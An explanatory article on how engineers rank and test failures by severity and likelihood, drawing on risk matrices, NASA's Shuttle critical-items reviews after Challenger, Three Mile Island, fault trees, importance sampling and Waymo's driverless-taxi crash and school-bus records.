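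In 2019 two car industry bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States and the VDA in Germany, replaced the RPN in their joint handbook with "action priority", a table that gives each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. With the ratings above, the overdose gets a high priority and the other two faults get medium. But a lethal failure with the lowest occurrence rating still gets a low priority, so the result depends on whether that rating is right.

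Risk matrices can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones. He also noted that standards such as the US military's MIL-STD-882C had encouraged many organisations to adopt matrices, but few researchers had checked whether they improved decisions.

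His example is a matrix with two levels of frequency and two of severity. A hazard that is low on both is a low risk, one that is high on both is a high risk, and the rest are medium. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5, and frequency is always 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 then has a frequency of 0.15, which makes it a medium risk, and the product of severity and frequency is 0.09. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35, which makes it a low risk, but its product is 0.14. Under these assumptions, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one.

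The pattern is common in safety work because engineers have usually tried hardest to make the worst events rare. The pump's faults follow it too. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's warning in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, using 12 infections that Canadian patients could have caught from blood transfusions between 1987 and 1996. The more severe infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81.

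On the real data, the risks that the matrix rated medium were larger than those it rated low, although it gave the same low rating to risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. To reproduce Cox's reversal, Vatanpour and colleagues had to fit a curve to the data and generate extra points from it. The matrix rated two of these points medium, with products of 0.21 and 0.5, while it rated TT virus, a mild infection from the real data, low with a product of 3. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform a decision but not determine it.

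Their data also show how much expected loss depends on the severity figures. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and the Epstein-Barr virus, a common and usually mild infection, a severity of 100. About one blood donor in a million had HIV and nine in ten had Epstein-Barr, so multiplying severity by frequency gives expected losses of 0.1 and 90. HIV's severity rating would have to be 900 times as high for the two to be equal. The severities were judgements, made in powers of ten, and anyone who thinks HIV should come first can reject them without disputing the measured frequencies.

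### When a ruinous loss deserves extra weight

A guaranteed loss of 50 units and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 50,000 have the same expected loss. Treating them as equal is reasonable for someone who faces many such risks and can absorb the bad outcomes. A small pump maker may be able to pay for frequent late alarms, but compensation for a single overdose would put it out of business. It would then have no later years over which to average the loss, so it has good reason to spend more on preventing overdoses than their expected loss alone would justify.

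Extra weight can also make sense when many people could be harmed at once. Every copy of the pump's software has the same faults, so a fault that depends on the date could affect thousands of pumps on the same morning. A hospital that could save most overdose patients if it treated them one at a time might save few if a whole ward needed help at once. Where engineers can estimate this additional harm, they should include it in the loss figure and not give the accident extra weight again for its size.

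A failure doesn't deserve extra weight just because each instance of it is dreadful. Suppose a death counts as 50,000 units of harm and a late alarm as 1,000, because one late alarm in 50 kills a patient. Suppose also that in a million uses, late alarms kill two patients and overdoses kill one, all in separate incidents. A team that tests for overdoses first because they are more shocking will save fewer lives for the same effort.

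A little extra weight on severity is enough to change the order. On the pump, raising the loss to any power above about 1.18 before multiplying it by the frequency moves the overdose ahead of the late alarm. The slope of −1.5 on Farmer's curve for nuclear accidents amounts to using a power of 1.5.

A team can also calculate what it gives up for extra protection against overdoses. If it runs 1,000 targeted tests instead of 500, and 9,000 ordinary tests instead of 9,500, the chance of at least one overdose in the next million uses falls from 0.4% to about 0.003%. But patients can expect about two more late alarms in those million uses, and the total expected loss rises by about 1,700 units. A company that one overdose would ruin might accept this, while a health service that wants to save as many patients as possible should stop at about 500 targeted tests.

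The results of testing can vary widely around the average. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with one fault that causes a failure once in 100 uses and five that each cause a failure once in 1,000. Its testers have six tests and want to reduce the total failure probability to one in 100, so they must find either the large fault or all five small ones. If debug testing reveals each small fault half the time, the average failure probability afterwards is 0.0124, compared with 0.0144 for operational testing. But debug testing has only a 4.1% chance of reaching the target, compared with 5.8% for operational testing.

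Frankl and colleagues also cite preliminary results in which debug testers did better on average over many programs but were more likely to leave a program unacceptably unreliable. How well debug testing works depends on how well testers guess where the faults are. A team that fears a ruinous failure therefore has a reason to keep some ordinary tests, even if it estimates that targeted tests would work better.

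## What goes wrong when severity alone sets the order?

A team that ranks failures only by severity can't choose among failures that could all kill. NASA had more than 2,000 such failures on the Space Shuttle's Critical Items List when Challenger broke up in January 1986. After the accident, auditors who could see how severity-first ranking worked in practice criticized it in detail.

### Thousands of items with the same label

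The presidential commission on the accident wanted outsiders to check NASA's review of its critical items, so the National Research Council formed a committee under Alton Slay, a retired Air Force general. In his first letter to NASA's Administrator, dated 13 January 1987 (in *Letter Reports to the Administrator of NASA and NASA Response*), Slay reported the committee's finding that NASA set no priorities among the items in categories 1 and 1R, whose failure could kill the crew or destroy the Shuttle, and did not consider how likely each failure was. The committee asked NASA to set priorities and to make probability an important factor in them.

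The list was also growing. In its final report a year later, the National Research Council counted 2,369 items in the two categories before the accident and 4,686 by November 1987. Much of the increase came from new rules that required analysts to list items down to individual components, even where several were identical, and to include pressure vessels. In the main engines' pumps and turbines, the number of items rose from 8 to 67. Each item needed a waiver from NASA's top level of Shuttle management. A manager who spent 15 minutes on each would need 29 working weeks.

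NASA's managers tended to argue that all these items were equally catastrophic by definition and so deserved equal treatment. The committee thought treating them equally could make the Shuttle less safe, because time spent on very unlikely failures left less for likely ones. It pointed to nuclear power, where analysts typically identify several million sequences of events that could melt a reactor's core. Only 20 to 50 contribute significantly to the risk, and five to ten account for 90% of it.

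Suppose a list has 1,000 items of equal severity, ten of which share 90% of the risk equally, and a team has time to examine 100. If the team picks at random, it will cover about 10% of the risk on average. If it can identify the ten, it will cover more than 90%. Even if its evidence is so poor that it finds only five of them, it will cover about 46%.

In practice, NASA's engineers distinguished among the items informally, and the official ranking gave them little help in deciding what to fix. By the final report, NASA had decided on 159 changes it had to make before the next flight. Most dealt with concerns that engineers already had from flight experience and analysis. Of the 48 changes to the Orbiter, the part of the Shuttle that carried the crew, only four came from the failure analyses, the Critical Items List or the hazard analyses.

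### The case for keeping the booster joints

The committee found that the written justifications for keeping critical items emphasised favourable evidence. In December 1982, for example, the engineers defending the solid rocket motor's joints cited ten flight motors without a failure, five Shuttle flights without a leak, and successful tests of 1,076 joints on the Titan III rocket.

The justification left out the differences between the Titan III and Shuttle joints, the erosion of rubber seals called O-rings on both the Titan III and the second Shuttle flight, and a failure during a test in which a motor was pressurised until it burst. Nobody added the seal problems of later flights. Data suggested that cold made the erosion worse, but the people responsible considered the analyses inconclusive, and the justification didn't mention temperature. Challenger launched on a cold morning, and hot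 gas escaped through one of its rocket joints.

In an appendix, the National Research Council showed how analysts could have estimated the danger from the data available before the launch. It used a joint temperature of 31°F, the figure predicted for that morning, and followed one sequence of events:

- The first seal in a joint erodes, with a probability of 0.95.
- Hot gas gets past it, with a probability of 0.29.
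- The backup seal erodes too, with a probability of 0.29.
- The eroded backup seal fails, with an unknown probability, because none had yet failed.

If the last probability is one in four, each joint has about a 2% chance of failing. The chance that at least one of the six joints of this type fails is about 11%, and the committee's 90% interval runs from 1% to 12%. The coldest joint on an earlier flight was at 53°F, so the calculation relies on a long extrapolation. The committee also did it after the accident, with limited knowledge of the joints, and presented it only as an illustration of the method. But even a 1% chance per flight is alarming for a single type of joint.

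### What NASA agreed to do

NASA's Administrator, James Fletcher, replied on 22 April 1987 that NASA had evaluated five techniques for setting priorities and was about to adopt one. It was also hiring two firms to try *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability and consequences of each. The firms would start with the unit that powered the Orbiter's hydraulics and the system that pressurised the main engines' propellant. NASA would decide whether to use the method elsewhere based on how the results compared with those of the existing failure analysis.

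The National Research Council objected to that comparison in its second letter, in July. It said a trial could be useful without finding a new problem, so NASA should also ask whether the numbers would have helped it make its original decisions, such as granting a waiver, or made it more confident in them. It also said two or three trials were too few to judge the method for the whole Shuttle.

The committee went further in its final recommendations than in its first letter. It wanted the criteria for a waiver to include both the probability of the failure and the probability that the failure would lead to the worst case. Top managers would concentrate on the highest-priority items and leave the rest to lower levels. But in the National Research Council's executive summary, the committee said it did not want NASA to "subordinate sound technical judgement to numerical analysis". It wanted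 probabilities to help experienced engineers notice and compare weaknesses.

NASA's new technique had little immediate effect. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (1989), which advised NASA's Administrator, looked at the safety assessment for the September 1988 shuttle flight, the first after the Challenger accident. NASA had selected 25 possible accidents and given them all the worst severity rating, loss of the crew or vehicle, and the lowest probability rating, "unlikely". Although the assessment now included probability, the ratings still didn't rank any accident above another.

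### Large pipe breaks and Three Mile Island

Nuclear regulators gave a similar priority to their worst case, a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a sudden loss of cooling water, combined with failures of the emergency cooling and the containment, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission put the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know it exactly.

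The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979 with an "extremely small and unimportant malfunction", according to *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (Kemeny, 1979). John Kemeny chaired the presidential commission that investigated the accident. A relief valve opened and then failed to close, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half the core melted, although little radiation reached the public.

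The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concentrated on large breaks and paid too little attention to small leaks like this one and their probability. Pigford, a member of the commission, agreed in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that small breaks needed more analysis, but pointed out that engineers had already analysed and predicted this type of accident. In *Three Mile Island* (1980), congressional auditors at the GAO reviewed eight investigations and found that regulators had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant, given their strategy for licensing reactors.

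The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. It covered leaks of various sizes and *transients*, events such as a loss of outside power that require the reactor to shut down. According to a summary in *All About Meltdowns*, from CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, in almost every case a leak would melt the core only if the emergency cooling also failed. The study's best-known result was that small leaks, transients and human error contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks did.

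In 1978, a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis complained that regulators had not adjusted their priorities to this result. The group also thought the study understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. When the accident happened two months later, regulators had a warning about small leaks, but they also had reason to doubt the numbers behind it.

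These reports show that regulators concentrated on large breaks and knew something about small ones. They don't show how much work on small leaks would have been done otherwise, or that this work would have prevented the accident. The misleading light, inadequate training and a poor emergency procedure also contributed.

The case also differs from NASA's because regulators had in effect ranked accidents by the size of the break. A ranking by final harm would have put the stuck valve and the burst pipe in the same class, since a small leak can melt a core just as a large one can. Regulators could reasonably expect a cooling system that coped with the largest break to have enough capacity for a small one. But a large break requires a response within seconds, which engineers automate, while a small leak can develop over hours, and its outcome depends on what the operators decide.

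### Ties and bargaining over labels

Ranking by severity alone left NASA with 4,686 items tied for first place. Its managers had a good reason for treating them equally, since this prevents a manager from neglecting an item because of a bad guess about its probability. But the order matters unless engineers finish all the work before a flight, and with that many items they are likely to run out of time or attention first.

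People can also change a severity label without changing the danger. An engineer who fears blame has reason to choose a high label, and a manager with a deadline has reason to argue for a low one. Even when the official label stays the same, people can ignore it. NASA had put the booster joint in category 1, which meant it had no dependable backup. According to the National Research Council, managers at NASA and Thiokol, which made the boosters, still considered the second seal a backup because it had held on flights when the first failed.

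A label can even give people a reason to postpone work. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that when regulators labeled a safety problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants, they could license an individual plant without solving it.

Probabilities are even easier to bargain over, though. An outside engineer can check whether a failed joint would destroy the Shuttle, but would struggle to check NASA experts' claim that a booster would fail once in 100,000 flights. It would help more to have someone with no stake in the schedule assign the labels and review the justifications. At NASA, the engineers responsible for a design usually wrote the case for keeping it, and the committee found no detailed independent assessment of their reasons.

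### Accidents that nobody listed

A ranking can include only the accidents that somebody has thought of. The National Research Council gives the example of a part that removed hydrogen from the Orbiter's water. NASA's failure analysis listed two effects of its failure: less capacity to store water, and poorer performance from an evaporator that cooled the Orbiter. A committee member found others that could do more damage. For example, the evaporator might shut down between 140,000 and 100,000 feet and affect the cooling system. There seemed to be no hazard analysis of hydrogen in the water.

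NASA's failure analyses also left out human error as a cause of failure. Technicians often took parts from one Shuttle to repair another, which gave them more chances to damage or misfit something, but neither the failure analyses nor the hazard analyses covered this.

Expected-loss ranking has the same weakness, because a failure that isn't on the list has no estimated frequency either. Analysts can find some of the missing failures by starting from a severe harm and working back to its causes, as the infusion pump's testers did from the overdose to the lost decimal point. Testers can also keep some tests drawn from ordinary use, which don't depend on anyone imagining an accident, although these seldom reveal rare faults.

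People who operate a system may notice things its designers miss. The committee thought astronauts and flight controllers had the broadest view of the Shuttle, and reported that controllers in training had found real problems on spacecraft.

### Small failures as warnings

Severity-first ranking can also lead a team to overlook frequent, minor failures that precede a serious one. In the committee's data from 23 flights before Challenger's last, 24 first seals in the booster joints had eroded. Hot gas had passed seven of them, and the backup seal had also eroded in two of those seven joints. No backup seal had failed, so a team judging the flights only by harm done would have counted them all as successes.

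Severity-first ranking can catch such warnings if analysts grade each failure by the worst it could lead to. By that standard an eroded seal belongs at the top, and the joint was in fact in category 1. The mistake was failing to add the erosion to the document that justified flying with the joint. A record of how often a minor failure occurs, and how far it progresses each time, would have shown managers that this joint needed attention before other items in the same category.

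That reply works less well when an accident requires two failures. NASA's analysts usually followed one failure at a time and didn't trace its effects far into other systems. Two faults may each look minor alone, as a stuck valve and a misleading light might have before Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. Operators there stopped the leak before it damaged the core, and the event attracted too little attention elsewhere.

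A clean record can also be too reassuring. Before Challenger, category 1 failures had occurred 56 times on the Orbiter in flight, and none had led to the worst case. The committee took this as evidence that some worst cases were improbable. But if each failure had the same chance of ending in disaster, 56 harmless failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that this chance was at most about 5%. A 5% chance of losing the Shuttle after such a failure would still be dangerous.

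### Extreme harm that almost never happens

Suppose a design flaw could make 1,000 infusion pumps overdose their patients at once, but only if several independent parts failed in the same second. At 50,000 units per death, the loss would be 50 million units. An analyst estimates that this would happen once in a trillion uses, so the expected loss is 50 units per million uses, compared with 50,000 for the ordinary overdose. A team that ranked strictly by severity would start with the mass overdose. It would probably never see the failure in a test, and it could use up its budget before testing for the ordinary overdose.

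The National Research Council's committee suggested that, in cases like this, analysts might drop a sequence of events that contributed less than 0.01% of the total risk or had a probability below one in 10 million per flight.

However, a cut-off is only as reliable as the estimate behind it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analyst has overlooked a shared cause, such as a power surge, that would make the parts fail together once in 10 million uses. That possibility alone adds an expected one failure per billion uses, 1,000 times the original estimate. The expected loss from the mass overdose is then about 50,000 units per million uses, about the same as for the ordinary overdose. The analyst should check for shared causes before dropping the case, which would be more useful than running thousands of tests that are unlikely to trigger the failure.

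### Severity for the minimum, likelihood for the order

The common remedy is to use severity to set the minimum level of rigour, as most safety standards do, and then use evidence about likelihood to order the work within each severity class.

The National Research Council proposed a version of this for the Shuttle. Analysts would list failures and hazards without needing to estimate their probability. Engineers would look for alternatives to any design that could lose a life or the vehicle. The failures that remained would go into severity categories, and analysts would rank them within each category by the probability of the worst outcome:

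**z = v × w × y**

Here *v* is the probability that the part fails during a mission, *w* is the probability that any backup fails too, and *y* is the probability that this leads to the worst harm. The committee illustrated the formula with three invented failures, each of which could destroy the Shuttle:

| Failure | Category | *v* | *w* | *y* | Losses per million missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
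| A | 1 (no backup) | 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| B | 1R (backup) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 1R (backup) | 0.01 | 0.0595 | 1 | 595 |

Failure C is about 60 times as risky as failure A, even though A has no backup. The part in C fails more often, and its failure always causes the worst harm if the backup doesn't work. The backup is also fairly unreliable, partly because technicians check it only every third flight, so it may already be broken when the crew needs it.

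The committee wanted numbers because words could hide such differences. Under NASA's new technique, one failure might be rated "likely" to occur and "unlikely" to end in the worst case, while another had those ratings reversed. Nobody could rank either failure first from the words alone, but with the probabilities the committee used in an example, one was 20 times as risky as the other. The 25 accidents all rated "unlikely" in 1988 had the same problem, and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel asked for a more quantitative method that could distinguish them.

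The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, too, now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement, an approach it calls "risk-informed".

Software teams often can't put a trustworthy number on the probability of failure, but they can still rank cases of equal severity by likelihood. The pump's makers could use hospital logs, complaints, near misses and the code's change history to decide which dangerous entries to test first. If nurses had twice reported an odd rate after a quick correction, quick corrections should come before an equally dangerous entry that had never caused trouble. The estimates need only be good enough to rank the cases. They can't lower the level of rigour, so a mistaken one does less damage than if the team had used it to decide how much testing the software needed.

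A team that uses the remedy can still make one mistake from severity-first ranking. If it puts overdoses in a higher class than late alarms and tests for overdoses until it runs out of ideas, it may have no time left for the alarms, which had twice the expected loss. To avoid this, it can complete the minimum work for every class before doing extra work on any, then give the remaining time to the tests that would remove the most expected harm.

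## How are rare but dangerous inputs found?

The 500 targeted tests of the infusion pump found the fault only because an analyst had suspected that a corrected entry could lose its decimal point. Engineers try to rely less on such hunches. Some start from an accident and work backwards to the inputs that would cause it. Others simulate huge numbers of situations and steer the simulation towards the dangerous ones, an approach that developers of automated cars have good reason to use.

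### Working backwards from harm

Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the accident at the top of a page, lists its immediate causes underneath, then lists the causes of those, and so on. Causes that are each sufficient alone meet at an "or" gate. Causes that must occur together meet at an "and" gate. A small tree for the pump with the mechanical limiter comes down to this:

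**overdose = (decimal point lost OR motor transistor stuck on) AND limiter broken**

The analyst then works out the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that can cause the accident. Here they are a lost decimal point with a broken limiter, and a stuck transistor with a broken limiter. Both include the limiter, so a test that shows it works helps protect patients against both causes, and against any unforeseen software fault that makes the motor run too fast.

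Fault trees become less useful when a branch reaches the software. The makers of the Therac-25 ended one branch of their fault tree at "Computer selects wrong energy", and a tester couldn't have worked out from that which keys to press.

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, later developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which looks at commands instead of broken parts. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and take each command in turn. They consider how it could be dangerous if the controller:

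- doesn't give it;
- gives it when it shouldn't;
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

They then look for reasons the controller might do that. For the pump's command to start the motor, "too early" includes starting before the nurse has finished correcting the rate. That leads to a test in which someone corrects the rate and immediately presses start. No part has to break for this to happen, so an analyst going through a list of parts could easily miss it. STPA doesn't give probabilities, though, and it can produce a long list of dangerous commands that a team still has to rank.

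In *fault injection*, testers cause an error on purpose, for example by writing 50 into the pump's memory where 5.0 belongs, and watch whether the limiter, the alarms or a nurse stops the overdose. This measures *h* in the expected-loss formula, the chance that a failure leads to harm, but not how often the pump would make the error by itself. The results can also mislead if real faults produce different errors from the ones the testers chose.

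### From an accident to a test

Testers can take dangerous cases from accident reports instead of having to imagine them. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. The child got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and hurried across the road through the gap in front of that car. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but struck her near its front right headlight. Waymo said the taxi had slowed to under 6 mph by then (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

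A tester could rebuild this in a simulator, or on a track with a dummy:

- **Scene:** a queue of five cars near a school at drop-off time, with the test car approaching in the free lane.
- **Trigger:** a child runs out between the last two cars.
- **What varies:** the test car's speed, the child's speed, and how far away the test car is when the child appears.
- **What to record:** the speed at impact, because a plain pass or fail would hide how badly the child might be hurt.

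A car's approach speed greatly affects how hard it hits. If a car brakes steadily over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount whatever its initial speed. In Santa Monica, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by about 17² − 6² = 253. With the same braking over the same distance, a car approaching at 25 mph would have hit the child at √(25² − 253), or about 19 mph, while one approaching at 15 mph would have stopped in time. A tester who recreated the accident only at 17 mph would learn little about either case.

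The details in the report also affect what gets tested. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, described the child as running from behind a double-parked SUV. A tester working from that description might place the child behind a single parked car and never test whether the software accounts for children coming through a queue of cars.

Waymo said its own model showed that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison seems to assume that the human would have approached at the same speed as the taxi. If so, it doesn't account for the possibility that a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a school at that hour. NHTSA is investigating how the taxis behave in those conditions.

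Waymo has also done this with many accidents at once. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But software may make mistakes that no human driver would, and records of human crashes don't contain them.

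### Why test-driving is not enough

Developers could instead drive their cars until the record speaks for itself. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far they would have to go. Both worked at RAND, a US research organisation. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With the formula for failure-free tests, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does at least as well takes

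**n = ln(1/0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles**

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. The same formula gives much shorter distances for less serious outcomes:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
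| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Test-driving therefore provides evidence about minor harm long before it provides any about deaths. These distances are also minimums. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise from 275 million miles to about 435 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

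### Sampling dangerous cases more often

Most of those miles are uneventful, so a simulator can skip them. A tester who runs mainly dangerous situations will see far more failures than real traffic would produce, and *importance sampling* corrects for the difference.

Sort driving situations into classes, each with a usage frequency *uᵢ* and a failure probability *fᵢ*, as in the expected-loss formula. The overall chance of failure is

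**F = Σᵢ uᵢ × fᵢ**

Now let *tᵢ* be the share of the tests that the tester gives to class *i*. Multiplying and dividing by *tᵢ* changes nothing:

**F = Σᵢ tᵢ × (uᵢ / tᵢ) × fᵢ**

The tester can therefore draw situations in the proportions *tᵢ*, count each failure as *uᵢ*/*tᵢ* of a failure, and divide the total by the number of tests. On average, the result is *F*. If a class is 1,000 times as common in the tests as on the road, each failure in that class counts as a thousandth of a failure. To estimate expected loss instead, the tester also multiplies each failure's weight by the harm it would do.

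Suppose, with invented figures, that one drive in 10,000 includes a stopped school bus, that the car wrongly passes one bus in 100, and that it never fails otherwise. The true rate is one failure per million drives. In 10,000 ordinary simulated drives, a tester has a 99% chance of seeing no failure at all. If half of the 10,000 drives include a bus, the tester sees about 50 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

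**50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 1 in a million**

with a typical error of about 14%. Ordinary drives would need 50 million runs to be as precise.

### When the tester guesses wrong

The method depends on the tester including every kind of dangerous case often enough. Suppose a tenth of the encounters with buses happen when the car comes out of a side street, as a Waymo taxi did in Atlanta. According to NHTSA, the taxi passed close to children getting off the bus and turned left around the front of it. Suppose also that the software passes half of the buses it meets from side streets but only one in 100 of the others. The true rate is now 5.9 failures per million drives, and 5 of those happen at side streets.

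The tester doesn't know this. To save time, every simulated drive has a bus in it, but only one in 10,000 has a side street. Each side-street failure then has a weight of 0.1, which is more than 1,000 times the weight of the others. This is what 10,000 drives would show:

| Side-street failures seen | Chance of this result | Estimated failures per million drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | about 0.9 |
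| 1 | 30% | about 10.9 |
| 2 | 8% | about 20.9 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 30.9 or higher |

The average of these results equals the true rate, but any single set of tests is unlikely to come near it. The most likely estimate is less than a sixth of the true rate. It also looks trustworthy because it rests on about 100 failures, which would give a calculated margin of error of only about 10%. If the tester had left out side streets altogether, the estimate would always be 0.9, however many tests were run.

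The best mix gives each class a share of the tests proportional to *uᵢ* × √*fᵢ*, which is Gutjahr's rule for measuring the cost of failure when every failure costs the same. Here, about 44% of the drives would go to side streets, and the typical error would fall to about 2.5%. Testers don't know the failure probabilities in advance, so a practical compromise is to give a reasonable share of the tests to every class that could plausibly be dangerous, even if it seems safe.

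### Letting a program look for failures

A tester can also train a program to guess where failures will be. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They had trained two AI systems in simulators. One drove a car around randomly shaped tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid figure and failed if the figure fell.

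A good system fails too rarely for the program to learn from its failures. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in its training, when it fell more often, to train a neural network to predict which starting positions would lead to a fall. To look for failures in the finished system, they generated many starting positions at random, ran the system only from the one the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until it failed.

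They tested five versions of each system. These are the median results:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to find a failure, at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Attempts to find a failure, guided | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in attempts | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Attempts to estimate the failure rate, at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Attempts to estimate the failure rate, guided | 750 | 15,000 |
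| Reduction in attempts | 14 times | 34 times |

The lower half shows how many attempts were needed for a 95% chance of an estimate within a factor of three of the true failure rate. The savings there are much smaller, because a reliable estimate requires tests that cover all the important kinds of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure. The search results alone don't show how often failures occur. Someone who saw a fall after 33 guided attempts and took 1 in 33 as the failure rate would overestimate it more than 3,000-fold.

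Random testing could be falsely reassuring. Uesato and colleagues trained the humanoid on about 300,000 attempts, and even that many random tests would have had less than a 95% chance of revealing a single fall. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't show which of those was the most reliable. The guided method found failures in the weak ones and picked a version more than three times as reliable.

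Uesato and colleagues' method assumes that the finished system fails in ways similar to its earlier versions. If training removes all the old weaknesses and leaves a new one, the network that guides the tests will have had no examples of it. They suggested also running random tests, which at worst doubles the testing required. Neither kind of test can find a failure that the simulator can't represent. Their driving search varied only the shape of the track, so it could not have shown whether the car mishandled rain or cyclists.

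In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained the simulated cars around a test vehicle to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in, when those moves mattered most. They then reweighted the results to estimate real crash rates. They also tested a real automated car on a track, where it responded to simulated traffic. They reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. The weights come from a model of ordinary drivers, so the estimates depend on how well that model matches real drivers.

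### Crash records in 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. This is almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes a car that causes no deaths, drives on every kind of road and never changes. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in five urban areas and combines many versions of its software. The company says it still hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes meaningfully, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

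For other outcomes, Waymo publishes its crash rate per million miles next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts in the last two columns are calculated from Waymo's figures.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo crashes | Expected for humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
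| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

Three crashes are few, but chance alone could hardly explain the gap between 3 and 58. With three crashes observed, the 95% range for the expected number over that distance extends only to about nine. The human benchmark is less certain, because many crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this in the injury row but not in the other two, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

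The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, did its own analysis using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, over about 50 million driverless miles. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS had to use mileage that Waymo disclosed voluntarily. It couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies because they didn't publish their mileage.

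The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of the study. The cars didn't use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and they often drove empty, so fewer people could get hurt in them. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries.

This is good evidence that the taxis do less harm per mile than human drivers on these streets. But harm per mile is an average dominated by common situations, so a serious fault in a rare situation could add too few crashes to notice in the totals.

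### Stopped school buses

Waymo's software had such a fault in autumn 2025. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's taxis sometimes stopped or slowed and then drove on while the arm was still out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The company had designed the software to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released a new version that predicted other road users' behaviour differently. With this version, a taxi waiting for a school bus sometimes moved off because the software determined that it was blocking the bus. The feature that caused the problem predated the release but had not behaved this way before. Testers who had passed it in an earlier version would have needed to rerun the dangerous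 cases after the change.

Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, but no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected taxis by 17 November and filed a recall in December.

The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a taxi with no passengers stopped in Austin for a bus on the other side of the road that had its lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

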